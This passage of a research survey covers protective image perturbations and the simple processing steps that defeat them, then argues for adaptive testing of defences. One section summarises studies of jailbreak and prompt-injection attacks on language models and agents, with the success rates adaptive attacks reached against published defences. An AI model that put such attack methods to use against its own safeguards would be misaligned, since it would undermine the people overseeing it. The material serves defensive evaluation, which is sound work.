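because $\delta' = -\delta$ is one of the allowed changes, and it restores the original picture. A classifier that does well on everything close to the protected pictures must therefore do well on the originals, which the adversary has never seen. The bound holds however the defender computed the perturbation, as long as the adversary's budget is at least as large as hers.

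Adversarial training can lower accuracy, as the example with dogs and cats shows. A classifier that must withstand changes of 0.02 uses only the first number and ignores the 10,000 faint ones, so it is right 84% of the time. Ignoring the faint numbers does no harm if they were meaningless to begin with, but if they carried real information, accuracy is eight percentage points lower than with training on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy to 83%, compared with 95% for ordinary training on clean pictures. The drop is larger on ImageNet, where they cite a fall from 76% to 48% for a larger network even on clean pictures. Adversarial training also takes much more computation.

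The developers of two later protections, REM and SEM, tried to make the shortcut survive adversarial training. REM computes its perturbation against adversarial changes to the pictures, and SEM against random ones. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, point out that both protections work only up to about half of the defender's budget. Their own protection, MI-UE, lasts longer. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures when every protection has a budget of 8/255:

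| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial, 2/255 | Adversarial, 4/255 | Adversarial, 6/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Error-minimising | 24% | 53% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Error-maximising | 11% | 22% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| REM | 23% | 31% | 39% | 82% | 86% |
| SEM | 15% | 19% | 30% | 87% | 86% |
| MI-UE | 10% | 17% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

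REM and SEM still work when the adversary trains with a budget of 4/255, but at 6/255 they have little or no effect. An adversary with a small set of clean, labelled pictures can try several budgets and keep the best model. The defender must choose her perturbation without knowing which budget the adversary will use.

MI-UE's 71% is consistent with the bound. The bound means that the loss on the original pictures is at most the adversarial loss on the protected ones, but training may not be able to make that adversarial loss low.

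### Compression, greyscale and what networks still learn

Countermeasures that take much less effort often work as well. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 older protections on ResNet-18. Applying JPEG compression to the pictures before training raised accuracy to between 79% and 82% for 11 of them. With the exception, CUDA, accuracy reached only 43%, but a countermeasure designed for its type of perturbation raised that to 72%. Compression artifacts do less harm here than they did with Glaze, because a classifier only has to identify what is in the picture.

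Converting pictures to greyscale works against fewer protections. It raised accuracy on error-minimising data from 18% to 89%, presumably because most of that shortcut is in the colours, but it lowered accuracy on error-maximising data from 31% to 21%. The adversary can try both steps and compare the results, so it doesn't need to know which protection it faces.

These methods work because the pictures still contain everything a person would use to recognise them. It is less clear why a network learns the perturbations instead. One explanation is that the perturbations are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the pixel changes is enough to determine the label. According to Zhu and colleagues, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found in 2023 that not all perturbations are linearly separable. Autoregressive perturbations, for example, are even less linearly separable than clean CIFAR-10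 pictures.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also developed a countermeasure called orthogonal projection, which removes simple linear patterns that predict the labels. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it restored accuracy to 72% on error-minimising data and 85% on autoregressive data, but only to 24% on SEM. Wang and colleagues measured 29% on autoregressive data, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

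Zhu and colleagues also found that simple networks can learn from protected data even when deep networks fail to. A two-layer network trained on data protected with autoregressive perturbations classified 57% of ordinary pictures correctly, about the same as after training on clean data (56%). Training on the same protected data reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 17%. The two-layer network is a poor classifier even with clean data, but its result is good evidence that the perturbation had not hidden the content of the pictures.

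Deep networks can also learn some of the content before they start relying on the shortcut. In one of the 2021 experiments, a network at first recognised up to 60% of clean ship pictures, even though every ship picture it was trained on carried error-minimising perturbations. It got worse at this as training continued, until it lost the ability. An adversary who regularly tested the network on clean pictures could have stopped training in time to keep some of that ability.

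### Starting from a pretrained model

In most of these tests, the adversary trains a network from scratch. In practice, people who build classifiers usually fine-tune a network that has already learned from a large collection such as ImageNet. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on protected versions of CIFAR-10. They compared six existing methods, including four other kinds of unlearnable examples (TUE, LSP, GUE and 14A), with one of their own, BAIT:

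| Training data | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, with light JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% | 81.2% |
| REM | 15.2% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| 14A | 41.3% | 65.7% | – |
| Error-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% | 68.2% |
| LSP | 13.5% | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| GUE | 13.3% | 23.2% | 60.9% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% | 15.9% |

TUE was one of the strongest protections against training from scratch but had almost no effect on the pretrained network. GUE kept that network's accuracy down to 23%, but the lightest compression in the test raised it to 61%. GUE also protected much less well against other pretrained networks, with accuracy reaching 71% on ResNet-50 and 72% on DenseNet-121. The adversary in this study wasn't especially good at fine-tuning and reached only 84% even on clean data, so a more skilful one might have recovered more.

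A pretrained network already has features that distinguish animals from vehicles, so it can connect these features to the new labels about as easily as it can learn the shortcut. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers step by step with untrained ones. The more layers they replaced, the better the protection worked.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that the early layers matter most. They divided a pretrained ResNet-18 into four blocks and froze some of them during fine-tuning. On error-minimising data, accuracy was 65% with the first two blocks frozen and 43% with the last two frozen, compared with 18% for training from scratch. In the frozen early layers, the features of protected and clean pictures were almost identical. They attribute this to the early layers responding mainly to the broad patterns of natural images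 and filtering out the finer perturbation before it reaches the layers still being trained.

A defender could respond by computing her perturbations on a pretrained surrogate. For error-minimising perturbations, Li and colleagues found that this lowered the adversary's accuracy only from 62% to 60%. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports better results when the defender also freezes parts of the surrogate. The best version held accuracy to 28% or less when the adversary started from the same pretrained parameters as the surrogate. Accuracy rose to 45% or more when the adversary started from different pretrained parameters, and a defender can't know which parameters the adversary will choose.

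BAIT changes the objective as well as the surrogate. Each class has its own perturbation. BAIT first trains the pretrained surrogate in the usual way, so that a bird picture with the bird perturbation gets the label "bird". It then adds, for example, the ship perturbation to bird pictures and adjusts it until the surrogate labels them "ship". This perturbation has to override what the network already recognises, whereas an error-minimising perturbation only has to match what the picture shows.

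Accuracy was 14.4%, close to the rate from guessing. BAIT also kept accuracy to 21% or less for networks pretrained on two smaller datasets. It was less effective on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 21% with BAIT and 56% with clean data. Guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%.

Stronger JPEG compression weakened BAIT, slowly at first. Accuracy was 27% at quality 20 and 68% at quality 10. Clean pictures gave 74% at quality 10, so heavy compression recovered most of the accuracy still possible at that quality, though 68% is well below the 84% that clean, uncompressed pictures gave. Li and colleagues give this result little weight because compression at that level visibly damages the pictures, but an adversary who wants a classifier doesn't care how the training pictures look.

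### MI-UE and DUNE

MI-UE, which did best against adversarial training, is based on a different explanation of why unlearnable examples work. Zhu and colleagues measured the mutual information between the features a network extracts from clean pictures and from their protected versions, which is roughly how much knowing one set of features helps predict the other. Across the protections they compared, lower mutual information tended to go with lower accuracy. To lower it, MI-UE makes the features of all pictures in a class as similar as possible, so that they depend little on the individual picture.

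With ordinary training, MI-UE reduced accuracy to 10%, and orthogonal projection raised it only to 19%. But JPEG compression restored accuracy to 81%, compared with 83% for clean pictures after the same processing. A purifier based on a diffusion model restored it to 86%, compared with 89% for clean pictures. Both are standard countermeasures that predate MI-UE, so an adversary could defeat it without knowing anything about it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these countermeasures work and suggest that this may be an intrinsic weakness of unlearnable examples.

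Wang and colleagues presented DUNE alongside their tests of the 12 older protections. It combines two perturbations. One changes individual pixels by up to 8/255 and pushes each picture's features towards a fixed wrong class. The other shifts the red, green and blue levels of all the pictures in a class by the same small amounts, so all the birds might become slightly redder, for example. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so a uniform colour shift largely survives it. DUNE computes both perturbations on five surrogates at once.

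DUNE did better than MI-UE against the countermeasures that both teams tried. With DUNE, ResNet-18 reached 13% accuracy after ordinary training, 25% with adversarial training, 29% with JPEG compression and 10% with greyscale conversion. The most effective of the seven standard countermeasures, a diffusion purifier called ECLIPSE, raised accuracy to 57%. Accuracy averaged 23% across ordinary training and the seven countermeasures, compared with 40% for the best older protection.

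The comparison isn't quite like for like, because DUNE limits its colour shift by how similar the pictures look instead of by the 8/255 cap. The total change to a pixel can exceed 8/255. When it does, Tao and colleagues' bound doesn't cover an adversary who trains with a budget of 8/255, which may partly explain why DUNE withstood adversarial training so well.

Wang and colleagues also tested adversaries who know how DUNE works. Adding random noise and random colour shifts to the pictures left accuracy below 30%, and combining the colour shifts with adversarial training helped only somewhat more. A simpler method, normalising the colour channels of each picture and then compressing it, raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 68%. This makes sense because subtracting a channel's average from every pixel cancels any constant that the defender added to that channel. In the same test, accuracy on data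 with older protections was 79% to 82%, so Wang and colleagues present the result as a sign of DUNE's robustness. But 68% is far above the 13% from ordinary training, and the adversary needed only two routine processing steps to reach it, so DUNE makes training on the data less worthwhile without making the data unlearnable.

### What the guarantees cover

All of these results are for particular networks and countermeasures, so some researchers have tried to prove that a protection will hold. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2025) uses parametric smoothing and other techniques to derive a certified upper limit on test accuracy. Parametric smoothing usually means averaging over random changes to a model's parameters. A limit derived that way would apply to models close to those the defender considered, but not automatically to an adversary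 who used a different network or cleaned the pictures first.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, aim for a guarantee that does not depend on the learner. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. With $p(c \mid x)$ for the probability that a picture $x$ belongs to class $c$, it is

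$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x)\right]$$

If every picture clearly belongs to one class, the Bayes error is zero. The software estimates this error from the labels of similar pictures, giving more weight to more similar ones, and then perturbs the pictures so that nearby pictures have more varied labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the optimisation steps are small enough, the perturbed pictures' estimated Bayes error is at least as high as the originals'.

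This guarantee is much weaker than it seems. It doesn't specify how much the estimate will rise. The estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of pictures grows, but for photographs, the software measures similarity using one known network's features, and classes that overlap in those features may be easy to separate using another network's. People can still recognise the perturbed pictures, so the lowest error any classifier could achieve on them must be low, whatever the estimate.

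The guarantee also applies only to the perturbed pictures, whereas the adversary wants to classify ordinary ones. Suppose someone mislabels a random quarter of a large collection of dog and cat pictures. No classifier can then match more than 75% of the labels on average, but a classifier trained on them can still learn to tell dogs from cats, because most labels for each animal are right. A high Bayes error in the training data therefore doesn't limit accuracy on other data.

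The perturbations partly worked in experiments. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 6% to 25%, and a network trained on the perturbed pictures classified 28% of clean pictures correctly. Unlike error-minimising perturbations, they also lowered accuracy when mixed with clean data. A network trained on half clean and half perturbed pictures reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for one trained on the clean half alone. An adversary who could detect the perturbed pictures would get back to 91% by discarding them. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5% even when all the training pictures were perturbed.

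## How defences should be tested against adversaries who adapt

Developers had tested most of the protections that later failed, but usually only against existing countermeasures. Such tests show little, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. DUNE's colour shifts, for example, survive JPEG compression but not colour normalisation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states an informal theorem that, for any attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it but isn't robust.

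A defence fails if even one attack works, so its developer has to show that none does. Random trials can't show this because they are likely to miss rare failures, which an adversary looks for deliberately. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

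### Static, generic and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected in advance. A generic test runs a standard attack program, which produces new attacks but isn't adjusted to the defence. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the finished defence and designs an attack for it. Running an ordinary purifier on protected pictures is a generic test. LightShed used an adaptive test by training a network on the protection tool's own output.

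Adaptive tests follow Kerckhoffs's principle, set out for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except a secret key. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and can't be worked out by querying the system. Adding the same secret numbers to every output of a network would not qualify, because the adversary could find them by comparing the outputs with the expected ones. The secret random number that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested for face tools would be hard to replace, because photographs already online would keep the old one.

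Researchers learned most of this by studying attacks on models, where the defender owns the model and the adversary supplies the input, such as an adversarial example. With Fawkes and Glaze, the roles are reversed, since the defender perturbs a picture to protect it and the adversary chooses the model. In both cases the defender commits first and the adversary responds. The owner of a model can update it after an attack, but an artist can't update copies of her pictures that other people hold.

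### Ten ways to detect a perturbed picture

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They began with an adversary who didn't know about the detector but used a stronger attack than most of the developers had tried. Six methods did much worse than their developers had believed. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack against each method, and these attacks defeated all ten. Five methods had added no robustness, three had added a little, and two had helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

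One detector was a digit classifier with an extra answer, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the adversary had designed the changes to fool the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner designed them to fool the classifier with the extra answer, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average.

Another detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected any picture for which the answers varied too much. It caught 60% of the pictures altered by the first attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner worked out that their loss formula was hard to optimise, replaced it with an average over many randomised copies of the classifier, and succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attack would have reported a fairly good defence. The detector was still the best of the ten, because on small colour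 photographs it forced the adversary to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.

### Gradients that mislead the tester

Most attacks on classifiers use projected gradient descent, as protection tools do. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails even though changes that would fool the classifier exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this problem obfuscated gradients when the defence's design causes it. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year relied on it, and they broke six completely and one partly.

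One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry $k$ of the row is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of 0.68 is encoded as six ones followed by four zeros. Suppose that a picture of a dog has 1,000 values, all 0.68, that the classifier scores "dog" 5 points above "cat", and that each additional one in the encoding reduces this lead by 0.01. When the tester's software checks the effect of a very slight rise in a value, say to 0.681, the encoding stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every value, and the software finds no change that reduces the lead. But a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, allows every value to rise to 0.71. Each value's encoding then gains a seventh one, the lead falls by 10 points, and the classifier labels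 the picture "cat".

The developers of thermometer encoding knew that ordinary gradients wouldn't work for attacking it, so they built a special attack for their tests. Against that attack, the encoded classifier was 50% accurate, or 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding's steps when computing the classifier's answer, but treated them as smooth slopes when computing which way to change the picture. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so adding the encoding made the classifier weaker. The developers had trained the combined classifier against their own attack, which was too weak to make it robust to a better one.

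Randomness can hide the gradient too. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers tested it against an attack that used a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called a test over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the patterns, and accuracy fell to zero.

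They also listed five warning signs. A tester should be suspicious if one large step works better than many small ones, if an attack without access to the model's inner workings beats one with access, or if random changes succeed where gradients fail. The other two signs are that allowing larger changes to the input doesn't help the attack, and that even unlimited changes don't bring complete success. The thermometer developers' own results had shown the second sign. Pictures perturbed against a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case.

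### Thirteen defences that mostly had adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were better, Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Twelve of the 13 development teams confirmed the results. The attacks used only well-known techniques, so the developers could have found the attacks themselves.

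Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had designed a new attack with the wrong aim. One defence, for example, had a separate detector for each class. When the main classifier assigned a picture to a class, that class's detector had to accept the picture too. The developers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of wrong detectors in general, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, making the classifier predict it and raising that class's detector score. This reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence to survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

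Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies this by showing that a program can do much of the design work. The program assembles attacks from reusable parts of earlier ones, which people had invented, and adjusts them to each defence. In a trial on 24 defences, it found 3% to 51% more adversarial examples than the best existing automatic tool for ten of the models, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

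### Defences of language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with defences for language models. Some of the defences they tested are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get an answer the developer has forbidden. The others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text, such as a web page or email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Most developers of these defences had tested them on fixed collections of old attacks or with generic attack programs, and had often reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

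Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using four ways of searching for attacks: following gradients, training an attacking model by trial and error, having a language model improve on earlier attempts, and asking people to find them. For each defence, they picked the methods that seemed most promising. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

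| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| A separate model that filters text | PIGuard | 71% |
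| A check the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | all cases |
| A check the attacker isn't supposed to know | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. The rates for different defences aren't comparable, because the tests used different tasks. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence, and information about how the defence worked raised that to 95%.

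Programs that need little compute are much better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, but people were still better at attacking language models in 2025. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human contestants succeeded in all of them, though this compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

Several evaluations in 2026 also found defences that failed against adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well on static tests with a small open model, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, since the static test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 that were known to be vulnerable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large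 Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But checking for known secrets is presumably much easier than recognising every harmful reply.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, reply that defences outside the model need adaptive tests too, since developers had also tested these mostly with static attacks. They tested Progent, which checks each action a model tries to take against a set of rules. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This adaptive attack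 was probably a poor one, since it did worse than the ordinary attacks. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the malicious instruction from Progent also made the model less likely to follow it. They call the result preliminary because it rests on one handwritten attack and one weak model. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 45% to 27%.

The strength of the attacker can matter as much as its knowledge. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models against one another in 100 scenarios, with the extra protections outside the models switched off. Attacks people had devised in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in every scenario. When the attacker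 was also Argon, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. A tester with access only to the weaker models might have concluded that Argon was secure.

### A test protocol for protective perturbations

A tester should first state the threat model, meaning what the adversary wants, knows and can do. For Glaze, the adversary might want imitations that buyers would accept, know how Glaze works, and be able to process the pictures and fine-tune any available generator. Without a threat model, nobody can say what would count as a failure. The tester should then stay within it. If a protection fails against an attack its developer never claimed it would resist, that is useful to know but doesn't refute the claim.

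The tester needs the tool and its code, and should be able to run it on any number of unprotected pictures. But the protected pictures in the test must stay fixed, as they will be for a real adversary. If the developers change the tool in response to the results, they need a new test with attacks designed for the new version. Glaze 2.1 resisted the methods that Hönig and colleagues had described, but this result could not show how it would do against a different method.

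Before crediting a defence for a failed attack, the tester should check that the attack and the measurement work. Imitation should succeed on unprotected pictures and fail on protected ones that nobody has cleaned. Otherwise the experiment can't show whether cleaning helped. Pleimling and colleagues' study of cat pictures had this problem, because Mist had no significant effect even before cleaning.

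Testers should then increase the attack's effort until its success rate levels off. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of search steps doesn't make the attack more successful. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps against the defence with a detector for each class and tried ten random starting points, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which suggests that their attack was close to its limit. By contrast, success kept rising with more attempts in the results that Narisetty and colleagues cite for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so no single figure describes how secure the model was. For protected pictures, more effort might mean trying more purification methods, more settings for each, and a wider choice of models. For safeguards in a released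 model's parameters, it would include longer fine-tuning.

Perturbations especially need testing on different models, because the defender cannot choose which one the adversary uses. A simple test is worth running before more elaborate ones: whether the perturbation still works when an adversary who doesn't know about it uses another model. Perturbations often fail this test. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to test against an adversary who doesn't know about the defence, since resisting one is the bare minimum, but that advice suits classifiers better than perturbations. Nobody can test on models that don't exist yet, but a developer can approximate this by making perturbations with old surrogate models and testing them on newer ones, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did.

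People should act as both attackers and judges. Attackers who didn't build the tool are more likely to try something its developers overlooked, as Hönig and colleagues did when they upscaled Glazed pictures before fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges could be fooled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. CLIP scores for painting styles need similar checks.

Finally, the tester should report the worst case for each picture. Let $h(x,a)$ be 1 if the protection on picture $x$ holds against attack $a$, and 0 if it fails. For $N$ pictures, the share that stays protected is

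$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a h(x,a)$$

Suppose one purifier defeats the protection on half of the pictures and another defeats it on the other half. An adversary who can try both and see which works defeats the protection on every picture. Scoring each picture by its best attack can exaggerate the adversary's success when the measurements are noisy, as they were in the best-of-four figures from Hönig and colleagues. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of ratings to choose the best attack for each picture and a fresh set to score it.

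### Whether any defence can pass

The tester gets full knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing time, but may use only the kinds of attack that the threat model allows. This limit keeps the test from making every defence look useless. Carlini and colleagues point out that a completely unrestricted adversary could alter the classifier's own parameters or change a picture into something else, and no defence against small perturbations could stop that.

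Some defences have also held up under these conditions. Only two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. The better one kept a classifier 47% accurate under attack with a budget of 8/255. That is far from secure, but it was an improvement over an ordinary classifier, and strong tests let researchers distinguish it from defences whose claims were false.

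Whether the computing time an attack takes should matter is more debatable. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise distinguish a defence that takes an attacker a few days to break on ordinary graphics cards from encryption, which nobody could break with any computer available today. This is right if the question is whether a defence can be broken at all. But an illustrator may also want to know how many imitators would take the trouble, which a worst-case test doesn't measure.

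*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail against an adversary with full knowledge still help against a weaker one. It measures how nine defences perform as an adaptive adversary without access to the model's inner workings gets stronger. Developers of protection tools could likewise report results against a range of adversaries, from a casual user with one free program to a specialist who trains a network on the tool's output. For pictures, results against the strongest adversaries deserve the most weight, because a method that only specialists use now may later become available as a free program.

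## Whether imperfect protection is worth having

Glaze's developers and the researchers who defeated it in 2024 both accept that someone may defeat any version of the tool, and they want artists to have protections that don't depend on technology. They disagree about whether artists are better off using Glaze in the meantime.

### Spam filters and false confidence

In their reply on the Glaze website, the developers compare Glaze to spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software, which are useful without any guarantee against future attacks. Imitators harm artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before someone breaks it, and the developers can then repair it. They say most artists understand this and will update their software and protect their pictures again when necessary. The Glaze Project presents the tool as a stopgap until laws and regulations catch up.

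Hönig and colleagues answer that improvements to a tool come too late for pictures already online. Even if an artist replaces a picture with a better protected version, an internet archive may still hold the old one. They also warn that a weak tool may mislead artists into thinking it is safe to publish. An artist who would otherwise have kept her pictures offline is then worse off than if the tool had never existed.

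The developers summarise this as a claim that nobody should develop or release tools that might later fail, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. Hönig and colleagues wrote neither, though the developers' reading has some basis. Hönig and colleagues warn about artists whom a tool makes less cautious, and they ask for better testing of future protections. They also sent the developers their results before publication so that the developers could decide what was best for users. They come closest to opposing release when they say that users of widely publicised tools need "exceptionally high degrees of confidence" in them, a standard the first version of Glaze would not have met.

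The LightShed team also thinks artists are still at risk, but wants researchers to keep building tools. Team member Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi told the University of Cambridge that the team saw its work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses".

A spam filter that catches nine messages in ten is well worth having, and its owner can update it before the next message arrives. An artist can't update the protection on pictures that have already been copied, so the comparison with spam filters is only partly right. It works better for new pictures, especially those that earn most of their money soon after publication.

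### Protecting old pictures again

Protecting a whole portfolio again can take hours. VentureBeat's *Glaze 2, new version of anti-AI scraping tool for artists, launches* reports that the original tool took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. At those speeds, 500 pictures would take 10 hours on the card or 61 hours on the processor. Version 2 was 50% to 500% faster, depending on the computer. In the user study, the imitators needed little more than an hour to clean enough pictures to copy a style.

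Ben Zhao, one of the developers, argues in UChicago News' *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that replacing old pictures is still worthwhile. He says AI companies constantly need new training data, so their scrapers will treat a page with newly protected pictures as new, and the pictures will end up in the next training set. This is plausible for Nightshade, which can damage a model even if the training set also contains the old copies. The argument is weaker for Glaze because a forger can choose to use the old copies, just as old, badly protected photographs defeated the upgrade to Fawkes.

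Replacing pictures may still stop a forger who takes them from the artist's website and doesn't look in an archive. But it can't affect models that companies have already trained. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, agreed in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that it was too late for pictures already scraped and used.

### When removal pays

The developers also defend their tools as deterrents. Axios's *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) reports that Zhao's overall goal for Nightshade is to impose a price on developers who behave unethically. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the team as wanting to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that licensing becomes a viable alternative. Similarly, the Glaze Project keeps Glaze's code secret to make adaptive attacks harder.

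A deterrent doesn't have to be unbreakable. It only has to make removal cost more than the adversary gains. Suppose he has $n$ protected pictures. Cleaning each one costs $c$ and makes it worth $v$ more to him, and he must first spend $F$ to find or build a method. Cleaning pays if

$$n(v - c) > F$$

The figures in this example are invented, except for the 217 seconds that noisy upscaling took per picture. A forger has 20 Glazed pictures by one illustrator. He expects to earn $100 from poor imitations of her work or $400 from good ones, so cleaning the pictures is worth $300 to him. Renting a graphics card at $2 an hour costs 12 cents per picture, or about $2.40 for all 20, which leaves him about $298. He also has to spend two hours learning the method, and he values that time at $40 in total, so he cleans the pictures. He would give up only if a protection made the method take more than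 seven times as long to learn.

A company, meanwhile, has scraped 100 million pictures, of which one million are protected. Each extra clean picture adds only one cent to the value of its model because it already has plenty of similar ones. Cleaning the protected pictures with noisy upscaling would cost 12 times as much as they would add. The company could instead spend $30,000 on a network like LightShed, which cleans each picture for a hundredth of a cent. After that cleaning cost, the pictures would add only $9,900, so the company does better to leave them out. But if ten million pictures were protected, they would add $99,000, which is more than the network costs.

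Protection therefore deters the company more easily than the forger, because only the company can use other people's pictures instead. But the more artists use a tool, the more a company gains from learning to remove its protection.

Deterring removal is also not enough to make the company pay for a licence. In the example, the company would pay at most one cent per picture, or $5 for a portfolio of 500, however hard the perturbations were to remove. The price would rise only if so many artists protected their work that clean pictures became scarce. Heather Zheng, another developer, told UChicago News that this is why Nightshade needs to work at scale, as a collective form of copyright protection.

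*GLEAN* reports that its team could not run Glaze from a command line, and estimates that protecting a large set of WikiArt paintings to train a removal network would take four to seven months on one consumer graphics card. At the hypothetical price of $2 an hour, this would cost about $6,000 to $10,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but most forgers could not. However, BridgePure needed only five or ten pairs of pictures to clean one artist's work, and noisy upscaling needs none.

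### When being left out is enough

Whether a protection has failed also depends on what the artist wanted. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways for the public to put pressure on technology companies. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data that a company needs. In data poisoning, they supply data that harms its systems. Vincent and colleagues write that if the company detects and deletes the poisoned data, the poisoning "reduces to a data strike".

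If a company used a detector like LightShed to discard an artist's pictures, it would be enforcing her opt-out for her, and she would have succeeded if she only wanted to keep her work out of training. Vincent and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. The browser tool AdNauseam clicks on every advertisement its user sees, which makes the user's click data useless and gives the search engine a reason to delete it.

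If the company discards her pictures, an artist who wanted to damage the model or force the company to pay has mostly failed. According to Vincent and colleagues, a few people can do great harm with poisoned data, but a data strike needs many participants, because a large model loses little from having slightly less training data. Discarding the pictures also doesn't stop a forger from imitating her.

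The company might clean the protected pictures instead of discarding them, since a network like LightShed can both detect the protection and remove it. Cleaning can leave flaws, so the company might still prefer to discard them, but the artist would have no way to tell which it had done.

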